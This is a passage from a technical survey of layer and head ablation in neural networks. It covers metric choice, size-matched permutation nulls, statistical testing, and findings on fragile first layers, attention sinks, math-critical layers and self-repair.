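### Accuracy at 0% and at 99.5%

Huang tested GPT-2 small on two tasks that show the limits of accuracy as a metric. On sums of two numbers up to 20, the model answered none of 200 questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the word-copying task that Huang also used to compare hook placements. Accuracy on that task can show a large loss, but it doesn't change when the model becomes less confident and still ranks the correct word first.

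The average log-probability of the correct answer was −7.44 nats on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying. The copying figure corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 44%. The model still chose the right word almost every time on copying, so the probability of that word could fall a long way before accuracy changed.

Chance accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four options is 25%. If ablating either of two layers reduces a model to that level, accuracy cannot rank them. Log-probability, by contrast, keeps changing even on tasks the model can't do. A fall from −7.4 to −7.9 on arithmetic means the prediction got worse, but it isn't a loss of arithmetic ability, because GPT-2 small couldn't answer these questions before the ablation.

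### Other components and other tasks

Huang split the 200 copying examples in half and used the first half to pick the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. On the second half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average damage was 0.029 nats. The average was 0.051 nats for another 1,000 sets, which had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads.

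No random set did as much damage as the selected heads. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the Monte Carlo p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. With $k=0$ and $B=1000$, this is 1/1001, or about 0.001. The result rules out a fluke of the first 100 examples, but the test is easier to pass than the p-value suggests. The damage ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), and with a ranking that stable, ablating the top five heads will do more damage than ablating almost any random five.

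To test whether the five heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted the damage that ablating them did to arithmetic from the damage it did to copying. In GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats, against 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). About two thirds of the damage also appeared on arithmetic. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run with 500 examples per task, where the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the same test gave a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The evidence for GPT-2 small supports the claim that these heads matter more than arbitrary heads, but not that they matter specifically for copying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines the same question for whole circuits.

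Ablating random components can also show that a model is fragile in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean ablation of heads with identified roles against mean ablation of heads with no assigned role. In Qwen3 models, ablating the identified heads did much more harm. In Mistral, both ablations caused sharp drops, so testing only the identified heads would have given a false impression of their importance. Random-layer controls need several draws because the result can depend heavily on which layers are drawn. In the Qwen3.5 experiment by Borobia and colleagues, the one draw that included the first layer dominated the average. Reporting every draw, or leaving the first layer out of both the targeted and the random sets, avoids this.

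### A control perturbation of the same size

Ablating a random layer may do less damage than ablating the selected one simply because the random layer writes a shorter vector. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control that stays in the same place and keeps the same size. The method starts from mean ablation and proceeds as follows, where $u$ is a component's output on one image and $\mu$ is its average.

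1. Run the intact model on 256 reference images and average the component's output for each channel (each coordinate of the vector), which gives $\mu$.
2. On each test image, compute $\Delta = \mu - u$, the perturbation that mean ablation adds to the residual stream.
3. Draw one random permutation $\Pi$ of the channels and use it for all images and tokens. For example, $\Delta = (3, 0, -1, 2)$ might become $\Pi\Delta = (0, 2, 3, -1)$, which has the same length.
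4. Run the model with $u + \Pi\Delta$ as the component's output, where the real ablation would use $u + \Delta = \mu$.
5. Subtract the damage of this null from the damage of the real ablation. Repeat with nine more permutations and average the null damage.

The result is the content effect:

$$C = \mathrm{damage}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{damage}_{\text{null}}$$

If $C$ is near zero, a scrambled perturbation of the same size does about as much damage as the ablation, so the damage isn't evidence that the model depends on what this component computed. A positive $C$ means that the direction of the removed signal matters, but it doesn't identify the information in that direction, since later layers may just be more sensitive to some directions than to others.

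Kousar and Zia applied the test to three sizes of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba, a state-space model. They ablated each mixer, the part of a block that moves information between image patches, and left the MLPs running. The controls were two attention-only models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. They tested all five models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in percentage points, except for the last column.

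| Model | Mean damage per block | $C$ averaged over blocks | Lowest and highest $C$ of a block | Content share $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | −0.16, +0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | −0.33, +0.25 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | −0.01, +0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | −1.25, +1.01 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | −8.75, +4.22 | 0.91 |

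In MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average content effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points. For example, removing one attention mixer did 1.13 points of damage, more than removing any other mixer, so it would have ranked as the most important in an ordinary sweep. But the scrambled perturbation at the same place did 1.29 points of damage. This mixer also received the largest perturbation relative to the stream, and across the attention mixers, the damage from scrambled perturbations rose almost exactly in line with their size.

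The test can detect content effects. In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation lowered the score by 9.66 points and the null lowered it by 5.44. In the first layer, the ablation lowered it by only 1.36 points and the null by 10.1. DeiT-Small's average effect looks small because these large, opposite effects cancel. The average is therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter, and a report should also give the effect for each block.

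Small damage also limits how large $C$ can be. Kousar and Zia correct for this with the content share $R$, the root-mean-square content effect divided by the root-mean-square damage, after removing sampling noise. By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T and differs clearly only from DeiT-Small. In MambaVision-B, the share isn't distinguishable from noise. MambaVision is unusual in how little damage removing any single mixer causes.

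Across the three model sizes, removing all the mixers of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals. MambaVision-T lost 20.6 points when all six attention mixers were removed, while the single losses summed to about 3.0. Scrambling the perturbations of the same six mixers, with a separate permutation for each, caused a loss of 4.2 points. But separate permutations destroy any alignment between the perturbations, and aligned perturbations add up in the residual stream. With one shared permutation per stage of the network, the scrambled control caused a loss of 7.8 points, still far below 20.6. For pairs of mixers, shared permutations reproduced most of the damage beyond the sum of the single removals, and only one of the four strongest pairs still did significantly more damage than its scrambled control. A group of mixers therefore carries content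 that single removals don't reveal.

The same pattern appeared when Kousar and Zia froze the parameters that let the Mamba mixers treat each image differently. Freezing them in a single mixer lowered performance by at most 0.23 points, while freezing them in all six lowered it by 1.14. Such small effects could also mean that the freezing code does nothing, so as a positive control they ran it on a small Mamba language model copying random tokens, and copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

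The findings also depended on the metric. Removing the last attention mixer of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy more than its null did, but lowered the log-probability of the correct class less. The rank of the correct class barely differed between ablation and null in any block. Kousar and Zia conclude that the differences in log-probability are mostly shifts in confidence. Such shifts are easy to produce in MambaVision-T because it gives its top class an average probability of only 0.61, although it is right 82% of the time.

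### Using the null on a language model

These results come from vision models, mean ablation and mixers rather than whole layers, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to language models. The method transfers easily. Zero-ablation adds $\Delta = -u_l$ to the output of layer $l$, and the null adds $-\Pi u_l$ instead:

$$x_l^{\text{real}} = x_l - u_l = x_{l-1}, \qquad x_l^{\text{null}} = x_l - \Pi u_l$$

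The following hook works on the same Hugging Face models as the earlier listing for skipping a layer.

```python
perm = torch.randperm(model.config.hidden_size, device=model.device)

def null_hook(module, args, output):
    is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
    y = output[0] if is_tuple else output
    u = y - args[0]                      # what the layer added
    y = y - u[..., perm]                 # subtract a scrambled copy
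    return (y,) + output[1:] if is_tuple else y
```

The null keeps the layer's update and adds a disturbance of the same length, but the resulting stream can differ in length from the ablated one. Suppose the update is at right angles to the incoming stream and 30% as long, and the scrambled copy is at right angles to both. The real ablation then shortens the stream by about 4%, and the null lengthens it by about 4%. After the final normalisation, this difference raises confidence in one case and lowers it in the other, so part of $C$ in nats may come from rescaling. Computing $C$ for rank as well shows how much.

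Scrambling can also be too harsh, because it moves large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia suspected this in DeiT-Small's first layer, so they ran a second null that keeps every value in its channel but flips about half the signs. Applied to zero-ablation, this null removes the layer's update from about half the channels and doubles it in the rest. It is a weaker control because about half the channels still undergo the real ablation, but if the two nulls agree, outlier channels are an unlikely explanation. The huge first-token vector in GPT-2 Medium would raise the same problem, and the experimenter can also leave that token position unchanged in both the ablation and the null.

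Researchers already use related controls on language models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the stream at one token with a random vector of the same length, drawn anew for each prompt and layer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes randomly chosen features until their combined vector is about as long as that of the targeted features. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shows that location needs controlling too, because pushes of equal length, each in the direction that would correct the model's answer at that layer, improved the answer margin by 0.023 at layer 40 and by 0.465 at layer 54.

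A control direction can have the same length as the direction being tested and still remove a different amount of the stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes one direction from the stream at all 80 layers of a model and compares this with removing a random direction. Removing the random direction left the behaviour almost unchanged, at 19 and 23 of 50 items against baselines of 21 and 23, but it altered the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so the control did have an effect. Both directions are unit vectors, but the amount removed depends on how much of the stream lies along each. In a stream with 8,000 entries, a random direction carries on average 1/8,000 of the squared length, while a direction fitted to the model's behaviour may carry far more. The experimenter should therefore measure the length of the vector removed in each case.

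### Intervals, selection and equivalence

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the average damage would vary with a different sample of texts. The experimenter computes the damage on each text, draws the same number of texts at random with replacement, averages their damages, and repeats the draw about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Each draw must keep the intact and ablated runs of a text paired. If the standard deviation across texts is 0.8 nats for losses and 0.1 nats for damages, the standard error for 400 texts is 0.005 nats with pairing and 0.057 nats if the experimenter treats the runs as separate samples. Resampling should draw whole documents rather than individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

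The bootstrap doesn't give a useful confidence interval when measured accuracy is zero. Huang's interval for arithmetic accuracy was 0.0% to 0.0%, because resampling 200 wrong answers can only give wrong answers. An exact binomial interval for the same data is 0.0% to 1.8%.

A control that uses a random draw adds variation beyond that from the texts. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect fell from 1.65 points with one permutation to 0.32 with ten.

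The largest damage measured in a sweep tends to be an overestimate, because selecting the maximum favors layers whose measurement error happened to be positive. Suppose 32 layers all have a true damage of 0.10 nats, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 32 measurements will average about 0.14. Measuring that layer again on new texts will give 0.10 on average, so the selected layer needs to be measured on held-out data. Huang tried only one split into halves. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests repeating circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap between the results exceeds 0.8, where overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two results combined. This threshold is strict for lists of five layers, since two lists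 that share four layers score only 0.67.

Testing every layer also produces false positives. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81% if no layer has any effect. Holm's procedure keeps that chance below 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold. A Monte Carlo test needs enough draws to produce p-values below these thresholds. In an 80-layer model the first threshold is 0.000625, but 1,000 draws can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so no layer would pass. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists suitable testing methods for screens of thousands of neurons as an open problem for statisticians.

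An ordinary confidence interval is not valid if you check the results during a run and stop when they look good. For a score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, Asiaee gives a simple bound under which 738 independent tests put the average within ±0.05 with 95% confidence, if the number of tests is fixed in advance. An interval based on the same kind of bound that stays valid under constant checking is about ±0.11 after 738 tests. Asiaee's more refined version adapts to the variance of the scores and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

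A claim that damage is zero, or equal to that of a null, needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few texts. The experimenter first chooses a margin within which differences don't matter, then checks whether the whole 90% interval falls inside it. Kousar and Zia chose ±0.10 points after a pilot and before the main runs, because null damage varied by about this much between permutations. MambaVision-T and MambaVision-B both passed, although MambaVision-B's content effect was significantly above zero, with an interval of +0.016 to +0.058. The margin should be small compared with the damage, but 0.10 points was more than the 0.08 points lost when MambaVision-T's least important mixer was ablated.

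### A checklist for a sweep

1. Write down the claim, the texts, the ablated positions, the replacement value and the main metric before running anything.
2. Score the intact model. If its accuracy is near chance or near 100%, use a continuous metric or different questions.
3. Divide the texts by document into one part for choosing layers and one for testing them.
4. Save the log-probability, rank and KL divergence for every token, and the logit difference if the task has a natural wrong answer.
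5. Run each layer's zero-ablation, its mean ablation and at least ten size-matched nulls on the same texts.
6. Record the length of each perturbation relative to the stream, and plot damage against it.
7. Repeat the ablations on a task that doesn't need the ability under study, and confirm that the model has some ability to lose on the target task.
8. If the claim concerns several layers, ablate them together and compare the result with a group null that uses one shared permutation.
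9. Compute paired intervals over documents, and apply Holm's correction to every layer tested, including those left out of the final plot.
10. For any claim of no effect, state the equivalence margin and when it was chosen.

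## What layer-by-layer removal has found

Skipping one middle layer of a trained language model usually leaves most of its predictions unchanged, but skipping the first layer severely degrades them. Researchers have found this in models of many sizes and several architectures, though some middle layers are exceptions, and researchers explain the pattern in different ways. Layer numbers below follow each paper's own numbering, which sometimes starts at 0.

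### The middle layers and the two ends

Men and colleagues argued in *ShortGPT* (2024) that the layers of large language models are more redundant than people expect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues zero-ablated each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. They used text from the Pile, a large public training corpus. In a second experiment, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They recorded the KL divergence from the intact model and the share of positions where the top prediction stayed the same.

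The models kept between 72% and 95% of their top predictions. This range evidently applies to the middle layers, because removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. It also covers only single-token predictions, and errors can accumulate over a long answer.

Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. A swap gives both layers an unfamiliar input but keeps both updates, so unfamiliar input alone probably doesn't explain all the damage from a deletion. Lad and colleagues take the result as a sign that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

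Removing a model's first layer makes it spread probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. The effect of disrupting the last layer varies more between models. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as removing the first in some models, but it left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that make predictions from tables of data. Early layers were the most sensitive to removal, and when a middle or late layer was skipped, performance usually recovered in the layers after it.

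### Effects on later layers and later tokens

A late layer can matter for the token the model is about to predict but hardly at all for the tokens after it. Csordás and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 70B, the 80-layer model in which skipping a second-half layer barely changed later updates but still changed the output. They chose a random position in each of ten worked mathematics problems, skipped one layer up to that position, and measured the effect only at the positions after it. Skipping a second-half layer changed almost nothing there, apart from a few layers near the very top, and it affected later predictions much less than skipping a first-half layer did.

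They scored each pair of layers by the largest relative change at any position in any problem, so one strongly affected token would have produced a high score. That makes the low scores more convincing, although ten problems is a small sample. The architecture explains part of the decline. Layer 80 is the last layer, so no later attention can carry its output to another position. But layer 45 has 35 attention sublayers after it, so its small effect on later tokens must come from what the model learned.

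Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which feeds the stream from an intermediate layer directly into the final normalisation and unembedding to see what the model would predict at that point. These early predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where the effect on later tokens disappeared, so the second half of the model seems to adjust the prediction for the current token. Harder problems didn't shift the work to deeper layers, whether the researchers varied the difficulty of mathematics questions or the number of facts the model had to combine.

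These results show that the choice of positions to ablate matters in a sweep. A late layer will look nearly unimportant if the experimenter ablates it only on the prompt and scores the later answer tokens, but it may look as important as an early layer if the ablation includes the position that produces the scored token.

*From Words to Amino Acids* applies the measure to 26 protein models from seven families. In most of the models, skipping a late layer had little effect on later computation, and in most families the difference between early and late layers grew with model size. The exception was ESM3, which was trained on protein sequence, structure and function together. Its layers with the weakest effects were mainly in the first half.

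Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on how much of its depth a model uses. They studied twelve models based on Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and located the change from building features to refining the prediction in three ways:

- the depth at which the updates stop pointing against the stream and start pointing along it;
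- the depth at which the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum;
- the depth at which the top five tokens of those two predictions first overlap by more than 0.3.

The table gives each depth as a fraction of all layers, for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model size | Layers | Update direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
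|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays roughly stable as models grow, and that neither harder tasks nor training on long chains of reasoning increases it. The stability within each column gives this some support, but the fraction itself differs between columns. For the 7B model, the first measure puts the change at layer 21 of 28 and the third at layer 27, so the number of supposedly underused layers is either seven or one. The measures can also be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Measured by KL divergence, a 1.5B reasoning model had an effective depth of 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on harder competition problems.

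None of the three measures involves removing anything, but Hu and colleagues also ran the skipping experiment and found that second-half layers had much less influence on later layers and on the output. This is consistent with the finding that late layers matter for the current prediction, because the experiment skipped each layer only at positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect at the positions after it.

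### Why the first layers are different

Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into the form that later layers read. Without it, they say, later layers cannot identify the current token. They also say the first layer depends only on the current token, which can't be strictly true because its attention sublayer reads earlier tokens too. The token's identity also isn't lost when a hook skips the layer, because the embedding stays in the residual stream. A better version of the argument is that later layers were never trained to use that identity in its raw form.

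Sublayer ablations fit this version. Nepal and colleagues found that removing one early MLP, in layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B or layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, made the model fail completely, while removing the attention sublayer beside it did less harm. An MLP processes each position separately, as converting single tokens requires. The first layers of some models, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, also make unusually large updates, which probably adds to the damage from removing them.

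Some early layers have a second job, which concerns only a few tokens. In most current language models, a handful of tokens, usually including the first, carry extreme values in a few coordinates of the stream. Researchers call these values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to the MLPs of one or two early layers. For these tokens, coordinate $k$ of the MLP's output is approximately

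$$\lambda_k \,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction that the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number for those coordinates. Because of the square, a token whose input points along $s$ gets an enormous update, while a token at a wide angle to it gets almost none. The residual stream then carries the values forward until one or more layers near the end write the opposite values and cancel them.

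Sun and colleagues also found unusually large single entries in the output matrices of these MLPs. These entries may be related to "super weights", a very small set of parameters that other researchers found critical for fluent text. Nepal and colleagues cite super weights when they discuss the fragile first layers they found.

Massive activations affect other tokens through attention. After normalisation, a token with massive activations has almost the same vector in every text, so its attention key is nearly constant, and many heads put much of their weight on it. Such a token is called an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add can put its weight on the sink, which contributes little to the head's output. Removing the layer that creates the massive activations shifts that weight to ordinary tokens, and the head copies their content into the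 residual stream.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of the first step. When the researchers zeroed the first layer's MLP update in Llama 3 8B only at the beginning-of-text token, the attention sinks disappeared.

A second experiment shows how much a model can depend on the sink. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. From that layer on, they zeroed some or all of the first token's vector where it enters attention. Zeroing up to 70% of its coordinates, chosen by the size of the normalisation weights, did not lower the average score across five tests. Zeroing all of them lowered the score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

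The model depends on the vector partly because it was trained with it. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the whole vector zeroed, it scored 52.4%. The effect also varied by task. A version fine-tuned for mathematics scored about 20% on GSM8K with or without the vector.

Much of what the sink supplies is constant. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which setting massive activations to zero badly damaged a model, while setting them to their average over many texts changed almost nothing. Zero-ablating the layer that writes them can therefore do great damage even if the layer passes on no information about the text. Massive activations and sinks don't always occur together. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a change to training that suppresses massive activations while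 the sinks persist, and Sun and colleagues got the same result by changing the normalisation.

This second job cannot explain every fragile first layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer that Nepal and colleagues found indispensable comes before the layers that produce the massive activations. Sun and colleagues attribute those activations to the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers (sublayers 8 and 10 when attention and MLP sublayers are counted separately). In Llama 3, by contrast, the massive activations begin in or near the layers whose removal stops the model from writing coherent text.

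A position mask could distinguish between the two explanations in any given model. The experimenter skips the layer at every token except the first, then skips it only at the first. If skipping it at the first token causes most of the damage, the layer matters mainly for the massive activations and the sink. If skipping it at the other tokens causes most of the damage, the layer matters for ordinary tokens.

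The cancelling layers near the end probably don't explain why the last layer is sometimes fragile as well. The final normalisation treats each position separately, so a huge vector left at the first position can't disturb predictions elsewhere unless another attention sublayer follows. The last layers are more likely fragile because their updates are large and no later layer can make up for their loss. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grew towards the end of all 16 models they checked.

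A layer that creates massive activations can also look like a specialised layer. Song and colleagues removed each layer of Qwen3-8B and found especially large losses on GSM8K at layers 6, 23 and 35. They call layer 35 the last of the model's 36 layers, so they count from 0 and their layer 6 is the seventh layer. Sun and colleagues report that massive activations in Qwen3-8B start at sublayer 14, which is the MLP of the seventh layer. The match could be a coincidence, but it would be premature to call layer 6 a reasoning layer until someone repeats the removal with the first token left intact.

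### A Mamba model with one indispensable late layer

The same ablation works on Mamba, a state-space architecture with no attention sublayers or separate MLPs, because each of its layers adds an update to a residual stream. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) zeroed the output of each layer of a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt was a sentence that named three people and then repeated two of the names, and the model had to supply the third. They measured the probability of the correct name among four candidates, which was 83% in the intact model.

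Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the model needed layers 0 and 39 (the first and fortieth). Removing most other layers one at a time had little effect, and removing about half of them together reduced accuracy only slightly. The robustness of the middle layers and the fragility of the first therefore don't depend on attention.

They also tested which layers need to move information between tokens. They disrupted this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layer 39, but 82% of them did not include layer 0. Layer 0's essential work on this task therefore seems to happen within each token's position, as the extended-embedding account predicts. Because every name in the test was a single token, the experiment couldn't show whether layer 0 also joins the pieces of words that are split into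 several tokens.

Layer 39 is the more unusual result because it is neither an early layer nor the last one. Further experiments suggested that it shifts information about each name one position forward and then writes to the final position. A sweep on one narrow task can reveal such a bottleneck, but in a sweep on general text the average might hide it, since few tokens there require the model to pick out the one name not yet repeated.

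### Layer 23 and the mathematics problems

Nepal and colleagues report a similar bottleneck for mathematics, a much broader ability. They removed each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by zeroing its weights, and tested the models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH500 and 1,000 trivia questions. Mathematics scores fell by 60–80% when they removed layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama. Trivia scores fell much less, and no layer stood out.

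The sweep covered four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on another model's reasoning, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in almost all of these versions, across all seven MATH500 categories and all five difficulty levels. This is good evidence that later training largely preserves which layers a model depends on.

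The critical layers differ in which sublayers matter. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both sublayers contributed to the loss. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer, and removing attention did very little.

The damaged models still wrote fluently. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Both models used the right steps but got divisions wrong. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, and 2,400/60 as 30 instead of 40. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. These are single examples that the researchers chose to print, but they suggest that removing a layer damages arithmetic more than reasoning in general.

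Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specialised layers. As further support, they clustered the token vectors at each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer. On mathematics text, the clusters changed most between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. These ranges include the critical layers, but each covers about a fifth of the model, and the mathematics result comes from a single long prompt. Nepal and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

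### Specialised layers or longer answers

Answer length is a rival explanation, because a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. Suppose that, whatever the subject, removing one layer gives each token a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, and removing another layer raises that chance to 1.2%. The table compares a 5-token trivia answer with a 100-token worked solution.

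| Error rate per token | Loss on 5-token answers | Loss on 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1.2% | 6% | 70% |

The two layers look nearly the same on trivia, but the second looks like a critical layer on mathematics. Length can therefore explain both the gap between the tasks and the sharp peak at a few layers, if those layers matter somewhat more than their neighbours for any kind of text. This crude calculation predicts smaller losses on trivia than the 10–30% that Nepal and colleagues observed, so removing a layer must also impair the recall of facts.

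Some existing evidence favours the rival explanation. Middle and deep layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B looked important on MMLU only when Song and colleagues had the models write out their answers. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, by comparing the likelihoods of the options, so the model wrote no solution. Removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, and smaller losses continued into the middle layers. Nepal and colleagues had the same base model write out its solutions, and found that removing one middle layer could eliminate most of its accuracy. But likelihood scoring may not test the ability in question, since a model that can't solve the problems without writing out its working has little accuracy to lose.

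A result from the hybrid model Falcon-H1 fits both explanations. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from the middle third of its blocks, accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K but only from 0.568 to 0.441 on MMLU. They suggest that middle-layer attention is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K also requires much longer answers than MMLU.

The trivia test doesn't settle the matter either, because Nepal and colleagues marked a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Some of the prompts, including the one for the base Llama model, asked for step-by-step reasoning, so not all the trivia answers were short. Small losses on long answers would count against the rival explanation if one slip could spoil an answer, but a long trivia response could be partly wrong and still pass. A mathematics solution had to end with the right number.

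The data from the original sweeps would allow a first check of whether the critical layers matter for text in general. If they do, layer 23 should rank near the top on trivia too, even if its lead is small. The experimenter could compute the rank correlation between the mathematics and trivia losses across layers, leaving out the first few, whose removal damages everything.

A proper test would vary subject and length separately. It would use tasks on which the intact model is about equally accurate and in which a single error makes the answer wrong.

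| Task | If the layer is specialised for mathematics | If length explains the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sum, answered directly | Large loss | Small loss |
| Worked mathematics problem | Large loss | Large loss |
| Single trivia fact | Small loss | Small loss |
| Sorting a long list of names alphabetically | Small loss | Large loss |

The first and last rows distinguish between the explanations. The one-step sum is a weak test because it might not require a layer that combines the results of several steps. A second measurement avoids this problem by scoring the intact and ablated models on correct worked solutions from the intact model, so that errors can't accumulate. The experimenter records how much the ablation raises the loss on each token, then does the same with non-mathematical answers of similar length.

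If length explains the original result, removing layer 23 should raise the loss per token by about the same amount in both kinds of text. If the layer is specialised, removing it should raise the loss much more in the worked solutions, and more than removing a neighbouring layer does there. The comparison should match tokens by the probability the intact model gave them, because worked solutions contain many tokens that are easy to predict.

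A hook that acts only at chosen generation steps could then narrow down the layer's role. The experimenter would let the model write a solution and skip layer 23 for only ten tokens, either where the model states the result of a calculation or where it describes the next step. The printed examples suggest that skipping the layer at the result would do more harm. If so, "arithmetic" would be a better description of what the layer supports than "mathematical reasoning".

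## Why small damage does not show that a layer is idle

Suppose skipping a middle layer raises the loss by only 0.05 nats. The layer may do very little, but later layers may also have made up for most of its missing contribution, another layer may do the same job, or the test texts may not need what the layer does. Any of these could produce the same small increase, so further measurements are needed to tell them apart.

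### Direct effect against total effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind compared two measures of a sublayer's importance in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays, and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token. To measure the direct effect, they applied the final normalisation and unembedding to the sublayer's output alone, with the normalisation factor fixed at its value from the intact run. To measure the total effect, they replaced the sublayer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and let the rest of the model run.

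Without compensation, the total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the experiments, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To locate the difference, they ablated one sublayer $k$ and recomputed the direct effect of every later sublayer. If $d_l$ is the direct effect of sublayer $l$ in the intact model and $d_l'$ is its direct effect after the ablation, the compensatory effect is

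$$\mathrm{CE}(k) = \sum_{l>k} (d_l' - d_l).$$

A positive value offsets part of the fall in the logit. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention in layer 20, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less after the ablation.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between the direct and compensatory effects explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, so the repair was incomplete on average. Ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers' direct effects were close to zero. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers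 had suggested as the cause of self-repair, so dropout can't be the general cause.

These figures describe attention sublayers and a single logit. A layer sweep also removes the MLP, and the loss depends on every logit, so an experimenter can't use the 70% figure to correct a sweep's results.

### How much repair varies

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They resampled each head's output in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the Pile, then repeated the measurement in other models on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

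Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was partial on average but varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M showed no clear relation between its direct effect and the change in the logit. The average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much repair occurs on a particular prompt.

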